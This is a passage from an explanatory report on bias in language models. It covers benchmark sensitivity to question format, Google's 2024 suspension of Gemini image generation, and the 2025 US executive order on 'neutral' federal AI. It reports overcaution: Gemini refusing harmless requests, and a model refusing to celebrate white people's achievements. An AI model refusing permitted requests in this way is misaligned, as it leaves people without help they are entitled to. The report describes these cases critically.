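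Training a model can help more than prompting it. *DART* (2026) describes a method that raised a small model's accuracy on such questions from 39.0% to 68.8%. It also reports that better accuracy can come with more harmful explanations, so the method includes a stage to find and repair them.

All these scores depend heavily on how researchers present the questions. Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, gave 13 models, including GPT-5.5, the same questions in 22 formats that varied, for instance, in whether the options had letters or numbers and whether the answer came before the explanation. For a typical model and question set, the format accounted for 90% of the variation in DiffAware, and chance differences between runs accounted for most of the rest. Some models moved from near the top of the ranking to near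 the bottom. A difference of a few points between two models is therefore too small to take seriously, unlike a drop from 77% to 5%.

### Google's pictures of people

In February 2024 Google suspended a feature that let its Gemini chatbot generate pictures of people, about three weeks after launching it. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that users had complained about pictures that showed historical figures as the wrong race. Wang and colleagues mention images of racially diverse Nazis.

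Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, explained the cause the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He writes that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since users around the world who ask for football players may not want to see only one ethnicity, but the tuning did not account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. A rule that equalises representation can thus improve some images while making others inaccurate. Raghavan adds that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

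### The federal order on neutral AI

The US government responded to such cases with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids it to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

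The order's main stated reason is accuracy. It mentions a model that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, and another that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other groups. Supporters can add that developers should not build their political views into a tool that public servants rely on, and that the order leaves private customers free to buy what they like. Michigan Public's *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies* (2025) reports that Trump said at the signing that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models.

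Critics object that the order is itself ideological. It lists unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism among the concepts that make up DEI in AI, although researchers study all three and a truthful answer about American history may need them. The wording is also vague, and a supplier that loses a contract for breaking the rules must pay for removing its model. A cautious company might therefore make its model avoid these subjects without making it more truthful.

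Under both the order and the difference-awareness benchmark, a model should state real differences between groups correctly and should not produce false pictures of historical figures. The order also includes discrimination by race or sex in its definition of DEI, so its supporters could cite the models that favoured Black and female applicants. The order and the benchmark differ on normative questions. For example, a model that recommends extra efforts to recruit Black teachers gives the answer the benchmark treats as correct, but an agency might see that answer as the ideology the order forbids.

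The order makes an exception for value judgments that the user has asked for or can easily find out about. Its implementing guidance must let suppliers comply by disclosing, for example, the standing instructions they give the model. Wang and colleagues similarly want anyone who writes a normative test to state the values behind it. But an agency that learns a model's values through disclosure still has to decide whether they are acceptable.

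### What better models could fix

The direction of bias in the CV tests depends on the model version and the prompt. GPT-5.4-mini had no clear gap in Gao and colleagues' test, and developers may well remove the gaps that Karvonen and Marks found in older models. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a language model must favour one race or sex. They show that a de-biasing instruction can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one, so an employer has to test the exact prompt it uses.

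Factual errors about groups should also become rarer, since questions about the law on hijabs or what past popes looked like have right answers. But this may not happen automatically as models become more capable. Among the ten models Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, the more capable ones had better CtxtAware scores but no better DiffAware scores. The researchers suspect that difference awareness depends more on how companies tune a model's behaviour than on its capability.

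People who agree on the employment figures for teachers still disagree about what to do, so a more capable model would not settle the question. A university that builds its own hiring model can choose a policy and defend it, but the developer of a general-purpose model supplies both universities that want extra outreach to Black applicants and universities whose lawyers advise against it. If the model recommends outreach to everyone, or to no one, the developer has made that choice for all of them.
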